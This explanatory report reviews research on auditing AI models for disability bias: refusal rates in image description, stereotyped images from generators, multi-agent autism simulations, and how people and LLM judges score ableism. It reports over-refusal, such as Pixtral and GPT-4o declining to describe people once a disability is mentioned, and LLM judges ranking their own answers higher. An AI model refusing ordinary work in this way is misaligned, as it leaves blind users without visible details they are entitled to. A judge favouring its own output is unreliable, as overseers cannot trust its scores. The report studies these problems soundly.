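Abstention can also hide differences between disabilities. Across all 15 models, the rate of unsupported inference is almost the same for mental health (43.7%) and mobility (44.1%). But the models abstained on 19% of the mental health prompts and under 3% of the mobility prompts. On the same assumptions as before, the rates among prompts the models answered are 54% for mental health and 45% for mobility.

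An audit should therefore report three figures for each model, preferably broken down by disability. The unconditional rate is the share of requests that produce a speculative description, and the conditional rate is the share of actual descriptions that are speculative. The abstention rate is the share of requests that produce no proper description. If a model refused every prompt, its unconditional rate would be zero and its conditional rate would be undefined, so only the abstention rate would reveal the problem.

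### When refusing is itself a harm

Some of GPT-4o's refusals may be justified, since developers might well train a model not to guess a stranger's diagnosis from a photograph. But a model can describe the person at the desk without diagnosing them. In one of the audit's examples, Pixtral 12B described a man in a checkered shirt and an apron, but refused to describe him at all when the prompt mentioned a possible vision impairment. Such a refusal avoids speculation, but it also withholds visible details from someone who relies on these descriptions, perhaps because they are blind.

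In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) treat unequal refusal as a quality-of-service harm, because one group gets worse service even though no reply contains an insult. They gave three open-weight models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, either current or in remission. In the first of two sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. Because every prompt mentioned mental health, the experiment measures the effect of nationality, not disability, but its lesson about scoring applies to both.

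Auditors often delete refusals before scoring. When Kashif and colleagues included them, the result became more misleading. With refusals removed, a word list for detecting bias scored Llama's replies about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, because the list contains little that would match a polite refusal. Llama's more frequent refusals about North Koreans therefore made its treatment of them look better. A second word list showed a larger disparity with refusals included, but only because it contained "can", which matched "I can't".

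LLM judges did little better. Llama flagged 14% of the refusals in the first set, and Mistral flagged 2%. A judge that reads one reply at a time cannot detect that someone else received an answer to the same question. Panda and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their judge both descriptions and giving abstention its own label.

Even counting refusals takes care. In the second set, a search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 of Llama's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Including them raised the refusal rate for North Korean prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times the American rate. Kashif and colleagues also recommend a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. This would help show how many of GPT-4o-mini's abstentions were really hedged descriptions.

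### Wheelchairs from every generator

Image generators reverse the task, since the prompt names the disability and the model must depict it. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on focus groups in which 25 disabled people repeatedly found the same reductive portrayals. For *Disability Representations*, Tevissen (2024) gave several generators the prompts "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". Later authors summarise the resulting images as mostly showing older, sad people in wheelchairs.

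The largest comparison so far, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026), found a similar pattern across 17 image generators, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. Each generator made 20 images for each of 352 prompts, almost 120,000 images in all. When prompted for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person, every generator mostly produced images with wheelchairs. The main results pool the models, so they don't show whether OpenAI's generator does this more often than Google's.

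Images that follow this default may score higher on a standard quality measure. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and in this study the groups of images dominated by wheelchairs and blindfolds scored highest. Disabled people may judge the images differently. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) compared CLIPScore with ratings from three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, for images from Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The correlations were between 0.02 and 0.13, where 0 means no relation.

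*Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, by Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues, estimated how much the choice of model affects images of autism. The team gave generators such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 53 prompts about autism in 2024 and again in 2025. The 2025 round added 53 control prompts about people in general or "neurotypicality". Coders scored each image from 0 to 10 for features such as a child, a white or male majority, a puzzle piece, isolation or the colour blue. All the generators produced stereotyped images of autism. The choice of model accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores in the first round and 8% in the second, while the difference between autism and control prompts accounted for 20% to 45% of the variation within each model.

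Users may help keep these defaults in place. In an experiment with 103 people, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that participants wanted the people in images to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them back to stereotypes. Autism has no reliable outward sign, so a generator that has to show it has little to use except clichés. Any developer who trains a generator to satisfy users faces pressure to make disability visible.

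The setting named in the prompt can also change who is disabled in the picture. For *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, Ertman (2025) generated 50 images with DALL-E 3 for each of four prompts. "Person with a disability" produced a wide range of disabilities, but when the person was a doctor, 94% of the disabilities shown were physical. When asked for a disabled doctor with a non-disabled patient, DALL-E 3 drew a doctor without a disability in 64% of the images and a disabled patient in 70%.

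### Do stronger safeguards change the picture?

Developers differ in how much they filter training images, block prompts and diversify the people shown. Differences in these safeguards could explain why model families portray disability differently. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked into this in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* by comparing OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which has extensive safeguards, with the more lightly filtered Stable Diffusion XL. They note that GPT-4o Image has safeguards like DALL-E 3's, but they did not test it.

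In the first experiment, each model made 100 images of "a person with a disability" and 100 each of a person with a mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. The team measured how similar the general images were to the specific ones, on a scale where identical images score 1. The default towards mobility impairment can then be written as

skew = similarity to mobility images − average similarity to blind and deaf images

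The difference is 0.901 − 0.816, or about 0.086, for Stable Diffusion and 0.844 − 0.797, or about 0.047, for DALL-E 3. Both models default to mobility impairment, but Stable Diffusion does so nearly twice as strongly. This fits Ertman's finding that DALL-E 3 depicts a wide range of disabilities, though backgrounds and lighting also affect the scores.

In the second experiment, on mood, each model made 300 images of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, which the team compared with the images of mobility impairment, blindness and deafness. One program described the mood of each image in one word, and another classified that word as positive, neutral or negative. Three human raters then chose the more negative image from each pair they were shown.

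| Measure | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorder images with a negative mood (automatic) | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| Physical and sensory disability images with a negative mood (automatic) | 34.3% | 62.7% |
| Times raters chose this model's mental disorder image over the other model's as more negative | 27 of 93 | 66 of 93 |
| Times raters chose the mental disorder image over a physical or sensory one from the same model | 46 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

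For mental disorders, the program rated Stable Diffusion's images as more negative, while the raters more often chose DALL-E 3's as the more negative. Tian and colleagues think the raters responded to context that the program missed, such as dark rooms and isolated figures. The study had only three raters, none of them disabled, and their agreement was modest (kappa 0.27). But all three chose DALL-E 3's images more often, and at least two of them agreed on DALL-E 3's image in 24 of 31 pairs, which would rarely happen by chance.

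The team suggests from this that stronger safeguards may amplify stereotypes by adding exaggerated details, and that DALL-E 3 widens the gap between mental disorders and other disabilities. The second claim is inconsistent with their own figures. On the automatic measure, the gap is 65 points for Stable Diffusion and 25 for DALL-E 3. The gap in the raters' choices is also slightly smaller for DALL-E 3, though that difference isn't statistically significant.

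The first claim is possible, but the experiment cannot isolate safeguards as the cause. The two models come from different developers and have different designs and training data. With DALL-E 3, a language model also refines the user's prompt before the image is generated. If that step turns "a person with depression" into a figure alone in a dark room, the gloom comes from a feature meant to make images richer rather than from a safeguard. The experiment also had no prompt for a person without a disability, so DALL-E 3 may draw moodier scenes of everyone.

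DALL-E, the more heavily guarded model, produced fewer stereotypes of autism than Stable Diffusion in 2024 but more in 2025. Wodziński and colleagues report that DALL-E's images averaged 2.91 stereotypes in 2024, compared with 3.92 for Stable Diffusion. In the 2025 round, the averages were 3.53 for DALL-E and 2.74 for Stable Diffusion. DALL-E's responses sometimes included a statement that it would draw an alternative scene to avoid stereotypes, but the images still contained some of them.

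Safeguards are a more plausible explanation for refusals to describe images, although refusal rates differ even within a model family. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which come from the same developer, abstained at very different rates. Asking for a neutral description cut Mistral Small's abstention rate from 35% to almost zero but left GPT-4o's at 41%. GPT-4o's refusals may therefore come from a firmer rule, while Mistral Small's seem to reflect uncertainty about what was being requested. For image generators, auditors could test the effect of safeguards more cleanly by changing one at a time within a single model. For example, they could run Stable Diffusion with and without a program that rewrites prompts, then with and without a filter that blocks sensitive prompts, using both disability and neutral prompts each time.

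## Simulated groups of agents, with one model or several

In ABLEIST's hiring conversations, one model wrote both managers' lines in a single reply. In a multi-agent simulation, each character is a separate agent, meaning a model with its own description, instructions and memory, and the agents take turns responding to one another. An auditor can then look for stereotypes both in how a disabled character acts and in how the others react. The characters can also run on different models.

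### Four students and one assignment

For *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, published in January 2026, Park, Beltran and colleagues simulated four college students who shared a dormitory. The students had from 1 pm to 5 pm to agree on a topic and format for a group assignment and finish it. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini. In each run, the team added "autistic" to one student's traits and made sure the other three knew. Each student had the label in 30 runs, for a total of 120.

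The agents talked in pairs when they came near each other, between 3 and 12 times per run. After each conversation, the software asked both of them interview questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered in character. The table shows how often the answer was yes. "Neurotype" means whether someone is autistic.

| Question | Non-autistic agent answering | Autistic agent answering |
|---|---|---|
| Were there difficulties with the other agent? | 58.24% if the partner was autistic, 43.23% if not | Not reported |
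| Were there difficulties because of the partner's neurotype? | 34.87% | 75.52% |
| Did you treat the partner differently because of their neurotype? | 76.96% | 38.57% |

The autistic agents nevertheless rated their treatment 9.21 out of 10 on average. Two coders read 30% of the interview answers for themes. The non-autistic students described themselves as patient, checked on the autistic student's progress and broke ideas into manageable pieces, and the autistic students were grateful. In one answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a table covered in papers and coffee cups might overwhelm Alex, a concern it never expressed about a non-autistic student.

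The simulation contained no sign that the other students avoided the autistic student, who took part in 443 of the 890 conversations. Random pairing would also put the student in about half of the conversations, because each of the four students belongs to half of the possible pairs.

### The double empathy problem

The autistic researcher Damian Milton introduced the term "double empathy problem" in 2012 for the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) contrasts this theory, which attributes social difficulties to a mismatch between neurotypes, with prevailing theories, which treat them as inherent to autism. If an autistic student says flatly that a plan won't work and a classmate takes offence, the older view is that the autistic student misjudged the tone. Milton's view is that the classmate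 also misread information as hostility.

Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini follows the older view. In its answers, the autistic student's way of communicating causes problems that the non-autistic students are responsible for fixing, so the autistic student can take part only with their help. The team calls this social dependence.

The interview text supports that reading better than the percentages do. An autistic person in a group that follows non-autistic conventions might well have more difficulties than the others, and the study has no figures from real people to compare with the 75% and 35%. Some of the answers also put part of the blame on neurotypical people, who, according to one, can misinterpret or overlook Maria's need for clarity.

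Every run had exactly one autistic student, so the simulation contains no conversations between two autistic agents. A sharper test would need them. If difficulties come from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic agents, two autistic agents should get along about as well as two non-autistic ones, but if the model treats autism as a deficit, conversations between two autistic agents should go worst of all.

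### How the questions shaped the answers

Only the first question in the table doesn't mention autism, and even there the agents knew who was autistic. Asking about autism as a cause seems to have encouraged the agents to blame it. Non-autistic agents reported difficulties 15 percentage points more often with autistic partners than with non-autistic ones, yet they blamed autism for difficulties in 35% of their conversations with autistic partners. If the 43% rate with non-autistic partners shows how often difficulties would have arisen anyway, more than half of those complaints blame autism for problems that would have occurred without it.

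The wording also explains why two of the ratings seem to contradict each other. Non-autistic agents rated the influence of autism on their behaviour at 6.95 out of 10, while autistic agents rated how differently the others treated them at only 2.18. The top of the second scale was described as treatment that was "discriminatory towards autism", so an agent that received a lot of extra help and no hostility could reasonably answer 2.

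Repeated answers are less of a threat than they look. Park and colleagues used a chi-square test that treats all 1,336 answers to the first question as independent, although answers from one run share a history. In the worst case, all answers of one kind within a run would be identical, leaving 120 independent observations of each kind. The standard error of the 15-point difference would then be

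√(0.582 × 0.418 / 120 + 0.432 × 0.568 / 120) ≈ 0.064

and the difference would still be 2.3 standard errors. It is probably real for this dormitory and this assignment, though nobody knows whether it would hold for a different task.

The design has two gaps that are harder to repair afterwards. Like the audit of image descriptions, the simulation had no control label such as "left-handed". The team also took its results only from the interviews and left the students' behaviour in the conversations for later work. An autistic student who proposed the topic and assigned the work in a conversation could still appear dependent in an interview answer.

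Finally, GPT-4o-mini generated every character. The team used a single model to examine how it represents autism without variation between models. Because GPT-4o-mini produced both the helpful partner and the grateful autistic student, the study cannot show how either would behave with a character run on Gemini or Claude.

### No mixed-model study of disability yet

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how agents from different model families portray a disabled person when they interact with each other. No one appears to have replicated the autism simulation with Gemini, Claude or a newer GPT model either, although the original paper called for this.

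Two studies come close to simulating a group of agents from several model families, but in neither did one model reply to another in character. Wohn and colleagues compared advice to autistic users from six model families, with 345,000 replies in all, but each model answered alone. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) had ten models rewrite Reddit sentences from discussions of autism, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person talking to other neurotypical people. Three further models then analysed the rewrites.

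Many of the rewrites failed completely. Rizvi and colleagues report that Mistral NeMo often returned only the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic persona while paraphrasing properly for the neurotypical one. This contrast is doubtful because they also report an average similarity of 0.859 between that model's two sets of rewrites, where 1 means identical in meaning. A bare heading and a proper paraphrase should score much lower. For the seven models in the main comparison, the neurotypical versions kept slightly more of the original wording, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

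### Whether talking makes bias worse

With no direct evidence on disability, the best guide is research on other kinds of bias. Borah and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, had agents with male and female names divide up tasks, such as repairing computers and keeping the sign-in sheet, in 111 scenarios. Each agent proposed a division privately, discussed it with the others for two rounds and then proposed again. All agents in a group ran on the same model. The bias score is the share of divisions that follow gender stereotypes minus the share that reverse them:

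| Model | One model, no agents | Agents before discussion | Agents after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Borah and Mihalcea conclude that interaction increases bias. Bias did rise during the discussion, though barely for Mistral. But GPT-4 was most biased when it divided the tasks without any agents, and replacing that single prompt with a group of GPT-4 agents would have lowered bias by 15 points. Whether bias increases therefore depends on which of the first two columns is the baseline.

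In a second version, the experimenters secretly told every agent to claim the same task. This lowered the initial scores of GPT-3.5 and Mistral to about 0.25, and discussion brought them back to 0.57. Much of that rise may just be the agents abandoning the claim they had been told to make.

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared groups of agents built on three model families. They used a version of BBQ in which the right answer is always "unknown", and counted a conversation as robust only if no agent ended with a stereotyped answer. In the hardest condition, the agents represented the social groups the question was about. The last column below shows the calculated score for four agents if each did as well as the single agent and they never influenced each other.

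| Model | One agent | Four agents cooperating | Four agents competing | Four independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.267 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.499 | 0.406 | 0.177 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.180 | 0.017 |

Four agents have four chances to give a stereotyped answer, so some decline from the first column is expected. Only GPT-4.1-mini under competition does worse than four independent answers would, so in that case the agents must have made one another worse. The last column is an extreme case because agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, but the decline for Llama and Qwen could in principle occur without the agents influencing one another.

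The comparison between families also depends on how the agents interact. GPT-4.1-mini leads Llama by 37 points when each answers alone and by 9 points when the agents compete. Nguyen and colleagues report disability stereotypes, including dependence, in the agents' answers, but their main results pool all categories.

Bias can also shrink in a multi-agent system. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that predicts students' grades by combining language-model agents with a conventional statistical model. Exposing several agents to biased material produced more bias than exposing any one of them. The system could still offset some of this bias by adopting the conventional model's predictions, unless the agent that settled disagreements had also been exposed to the biased material.

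### Bias that a single prompt cannot reveal

Interaction can also produce a preference that no agent showed at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked a letter, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each group eventually settled on one letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference among ten letters on their first move, but their groups settled on some letters far more often than others.

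The cause is how agents respond to their own history. In one experiment with two letters, an agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M 85% of the time. When the order was reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This preference for M doesn't appear on the first move, when there is no history, but over many rounds it decides the outcome. Critics argued that the models might be repeating what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the researchers deliberately chose a standard game to study how groups behave in it.

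In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with pairs of words that have social meaning, such as "her" and "his", and tested four models. Individually, the models had nearly identical tendencies on that pair, but in groups Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

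Group size also affected which word the agents chose. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", 60% of groups of three that reached agreement settled on "African", compared with 72% of groups of ten and 98% of groups of 100. Two model families could therefore look alike in a single-prompt audit of disability and still differ once their agents work in groups. We don't know whether this happens with portrayals of disabled people, since writing a story about a blind accountant involves much more than choosing between two words.

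### When the agents run on different models

The studies in the last two subsections either ran each group on a single language model or did not compare mixed groups with unmixed ones. The closest thing to a mixed-model bias test is a small part of *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026). Agents divided 100% of their support among three people who differed in age, gender and race, for example when deciding on a visa or an organ transplant. The team treated any unequal division as bias and measured it with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. They then divided each coefficient by the first agent's, so a score of 2 means the division was twice as unequal as the first agent's.

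| Models in the group | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini only | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 only | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.26 | 1.44 |

The mixed group's ratio falls between those of the two single-model groups, so mixing families neither cancelled the bias nor made it worse than in the worst single-model group. But these ratios don't show which group was the most biased. A model that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 has a ratio of 2, while one that goes from 0.40 to 0.48 has a ratio of 1.2 but is far more unequal throughout. The instructions also told agents to consider age, race and gender, so a strong preference may partly result from following them. Because Li and colleagues did not swap the two models' positions in the group, their result cannot show which model influenced the other.

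*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined that question with a naming game in which each model started with its own meaningless five-letter label. In groups of 12 larger and 12 smaller models from the same family, the larger model's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5, against 50% by chance. A group of three similarly sized models, Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, had no clear winner. The researchers think larger models stick more closely to the majority in their own memory and so give way less.

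If stereotypes spread in the same way, a strong model that infantilises disabled people could lead a weaker, more respectful model to do the same. But stereotypes may well spread differently. The labels had no meaning for either model, whereas a model may have firm habits about disability from its training that a stronger partner would not change.

Models may also behave differently when they know which models their partners are. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), agents' behaviour profiles were less similar in mixed groups (0.56, where 1 is identical) than in same-model groups (0.85). When the agents had real model names instead of neutral ones, the similarity in mixed groups rose to 0.77. Labelling one agent "Claude" and another "Gemini" may therefore change the difference that an audit is meant to measure.

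### Crossing two models over two roles

To find out how much each model contributes, an auditor can have two models, A and B, play both roles in every combination. One role is the disabled agent and the other is the partner. The first letter below stands for the disabled agent's model and the second for the partner's:

- **AA:** model A plays both.
- **AB:** A plays the disabled agent and B the partner.
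- **BA:** B plays the disabled agent and A the partner.
- **BB:** model B plays both.

*From Single to Societal* (2025), a partial precedent, measured how often agents with one persona persuaded agents with another. It counted each direction separately, so white agents persuading Black agents was a different result from Black agents persuading white agents. It makes sense to do the same when the agents differ in model as well as in persona.

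Each combination also needs a neutral version, with the same characters and task but no disability, so that the auditor can calculate its disability effect. The outcome might be the share of conversations in which the partner makes the other student's decisions. Written as AA, AB, BA and BB, the four disability effects give three quantities:

effect of the disabled agent's model = ½ × [(AA − BA) + (AB − BB)]

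effect of the partner's model = ½ × [(AA − AB) + (BA − BB)]

effect of the combination = (AA − AB) − (BA − BB)

The next table uses invented numbers. In all three cases, the disability effect is 30 points for AA and 12 for BB, so an auditor who ran only single-model groups would report the same 18-point gap each time.

| Invented case | AA | AB | BA | BB | Disabled agent's model | Partner's model | Combination |
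|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

In case 1, model A writes disabled characters who let others make their decisions, whoever they are talking to, so a developer would have to change how A speaks as a disabled person. In case 2, A writes partners who take over, whoever the disabled character is, so the developer would have to change how A speaks to a disabled person.

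Case 3 is a mixture. Replacing B with A in one role adds only 2 points (AB) or 4 points (BA) to the 12 points of BB. If these increases added up, AA would have an effect of 18 points, but it has 30. The extra 12 points arise only when A plays both roles, perhaps because the passive disabled character and the overbearing partner it produces encourage each other. GPT-4o-mini's grateful autistic students and attentive classmates could be an example, but a simulation with one model cannot show whether they are.

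The interviewer and the judge have to stay the same in all four combinations. The interviewer should use fixed questions that don't name the disability. Even then, if the agents answer for themselves, a difference may come from how A and B answer questionnaires rather than from what happened between them. The auditor can avoid this by having a third model, from neither family, read each transcript and answer the same questions about it. The judge should also come from neither family.

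The studies above also suggest several other design choices. The two models should be of similar strength, or the stronger one may dominate for reasons unrelated to disability. The prompts should not identify either model to the other. Each model should speak first in half of the runs. Each agent should also give its view privately before the conversation, so that the auditor can separate that initial view from the effects of the exchange. Runs with two simulated autistic students would provide the missing test of the double empathy problem.

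The combination effect takes the most runs to measure. With n independent runs for each version of each combination, the standard error of a single disability effect is at most √(0.5/n). The effect of each role has the same standard error, and the combination effect has twice that. With 120 runs per version, as many as the autism simulation had in total, these standard errors are at most 6.5 and 13 points, so the 12-point combination effect in case 3 would be hard to distinguish from random variation. To reduce the combination effect's standard error to 4 points, the auditor would need up to 1,250 runs per version, or 10,000 runs across the four combinations and two versions of each, for one pair of models and one template.

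## Who does the scoring: disabled people, other annotators and AI judges

Every comparison so far depends on a person or a program deciding whether a passage is pitying, infantilising or fine. If a scorer is too lenient with every model to the same degree, the scores are wrong but the order of the models is usually right. Scoring produces a false difference between families when the scorer's mistakes depend on which model wrote the text, and it misses a real difference when the scorer can't detect the harm at all.

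### One compliment, four scorers

Before the ABLEIST audit, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist, and compared ratings from toxicity filters, four language models, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people. One comment reads "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see". Its VADER score in the table is calculated with the formula given earlier, using ratings of about 2.8 each for "wow" and "amazing".

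| Scorer | Score | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | About 0.8 | −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) |
| Toxicity filters | 3.3 to 4.0, averaged over all the ableist comments | Toxicity, up to 10 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.6 | Toxicity, up to 10 |
| Disabled people | 8.4 | Toxicity, up to 10 |

Toxicity filters are programs that websites use to catch abusive posts. The three in this study were Google's Perspective, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation tool. The paper reports only their average scores, but this comment probably scored below average, because the filters did worse on well-meant ableism than on open abuse.

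Suppose model A fills its stories with compliments like this one, while model B's characters doubt that a blind colleague can do the job. VADER would rate A as the better model, a toxicity filter would probably find nothing wrong with either, and disabled readers might object to both. When Phutane and colleagues ran four filters on the hiring dialogues in ABLEIST, no dialogue scored above 0.3, their threshold for flagging a text, and most scores were close to zero. An auditor with only these filters would have reported six equally harmless models, although the share of dialogues with tokenism ranged from 41% to 84% across them.

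Language models make better scorers, but they disagree with one another. These are the average ableism ratings from the comment study, on a scale up to 10:

| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
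| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

Claude rates both kinds of comment high, while Gemini rates both low. An audit that counted every comment rated above 6 as ableist would therefore find far more harm with Claude as the judge than with Gemini. Claude also gave 6.6 to a comment pointing out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the same comment 1.33. An audit with Claude as the judge could score a model as ableist for criticizing ableism.

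Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. Phutane and colleagues gave human participants definitions of toxicity and ableism but gave the language models none, to see how they performed without help.

### How ABLEIST built and checked its judge

For ABLEIST, four experts with lived experience of disability each labelled five dialogues and helped revise the definitions of the harms. Two of the four had experienced ableism in India. Three of the paper's authors then labelled 20 dialogues independently, discussed their disagreements and repeated this twice with new dialogues. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect, as with kappa), rose from 0.366 to 0.655 and then 0.71.

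The rise in agreement shows that three researchers learned to apply the same rules, but not that disabled people would agree with their labels, since the calculation excludes the four experts' labels. Agreement varied by harm. In the last round it was 0.92 for inspiration porn but only 0.48 for technoableism, down from 0.80 in the first round. These figures are unstable because each round had only 20 dialogues, but technoableism requires an especially fine distinction.

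Two of the authors labelled a further 105 dialogues, for a total of 165. Phutane and colleagues used 100 of these to compare five candidate judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their measure was macro F1. For a single label,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct uses of the label, FP the number of times the judge used it wrongly and FN the number of times the judge missed it. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "harm present" and the F1 for "harm absent", so a judge can't do well just by calling everything harmful.

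GPT-5-chat-latest did best, with macro F1 scores on 100 dialogues ranging from 0.748 for anticipated ableism to 0.967 for tokenism. The team used the same dialogues to choose the judge and its settings, which inflates these scores. On 60 other dialogues, its scores ranged from 0.783 to 0.877. Its tokenism score fell to 0.848, with 9 of the 60 labels wrong, and it got 6 labels wrong for inspiration porn.

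Errors on this scale could distort the gaps between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but they probably don't account for them entirely. If the judge got 15% of tokenism labels wrong for each model, always overcounting for GPT-4.1 and undercounting for Gemini, the errors would add 30 points to the gap, which was reported as 34 points. For inspiration porn, such errors could add at most 20 points, which is about the size of the reported gap. Such perfectly opposed errors are unlikely, but the calculation assumes that the judge was wrong equally often about both models, and the paper reports error rates for each harm but not for each audited model.

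The team did not try a Gemini judge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to the best judge, with a macro F1 of 0.701 to 0.910, so the team could have used it as a second judge from another family.

### What disabled people think of AI judgements

In the comment study, 40 disabled people also reviewed the models' explanations of why 25 comments were or weren't ableist. They appreciated the explanations for being short and recognising common kinds of ableism, but found many of them generic, clinical or judgemental. One participant described them as "condemnation with no explanation". Some explanations included made-up context. Gemini's explanation for the comment "You should learn to be happy for other people" was that it casts disabled people as selfish, and another participant said this missed the point.

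*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports a more favourable response to AI annotations. The researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a character with a different disability, and recruited 110 people with those disabilities to mark ableist phrases, explain the problems and suggest corrections. They merged the answers into one "human" annotation per story and had GPT-4o annotate the same stories. Just over 100 other disabled people then rated both versions. On average, they agreed with each version 72.3% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's annotations, 23.4% preferred the human ones and 32.7% had no preference.

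Participants in both studies thought that the AI lacked warmth, and those in Smith and colleagues' study credited the human annotations with emotional depth and a better grasp of disability culture. The studies differ on whether disabled people are satisfied with the AI's judgements, and differences in design could explain much of this. Phutane and colleagues compared ratings that people and models had made separately. Smith and colleagues showed people a finished annotation and asked whether they agreed, which is easier than reaching the same judgement unprompted. Their participants also believed that both annotations came from an AI. GPT-4o had drafted the "human" version by merging several people's answers, and the researchers had edited it. Participants criticised it as wordy and inconsistent. They preferred the AI's version partly because it was easier to read, which has little to do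 with whether the AI would count harms correctly.

The most important limitation for an auditor is that participants rated only the sentences that an annotator had flagged. Their 72.3% agreement therefore helps estimate false alarms, but not how much ableism GPT-4o missed. The researchers also kept generating stories until most of their pilot readers found ableism in them, so even a judge that flagged too much would often have been right.

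Disabled annotators also disagreed with each other. In one story a blind woman, Emily, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews, and a third of participants considered this ableist. Agreement among those who marked the stories (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.175 for reduced mobility to 0.396 for intellectual and learning disabilities. ABLEIST reports much higher agreement among its three authors, who annotated after long discussions of the rules. High agreement helps compare models consistently, but it can come from training a few people to share one view. An audit could instead report the share of disabled annotators who objected to a passage, so the sentence about Emily would score 0.33 rather than a yes or no.

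### Judges that favour their own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text by itself or by similar models. It is hard to measure because a judge may rank its own answer first simply because the answer is best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

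Eight models answered 620 medical questions from clinicians, and each then scored and ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. If the other seven models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the rank bias is 3. The score bias in the table makes the same comparison using marks out of 5, and a positive number means that a model scores its own answer higher than the others do.

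| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges moved their own answers up the ranking, by 1.22 places on average, and the two GPT judges moved theirs the most. But GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, presumably because it scores every model harshly. Harm labels resemble scores more than ranks, so the GPT judges' strong preference for their own answers in the rankings may not carry over to an audit of stereotypes.

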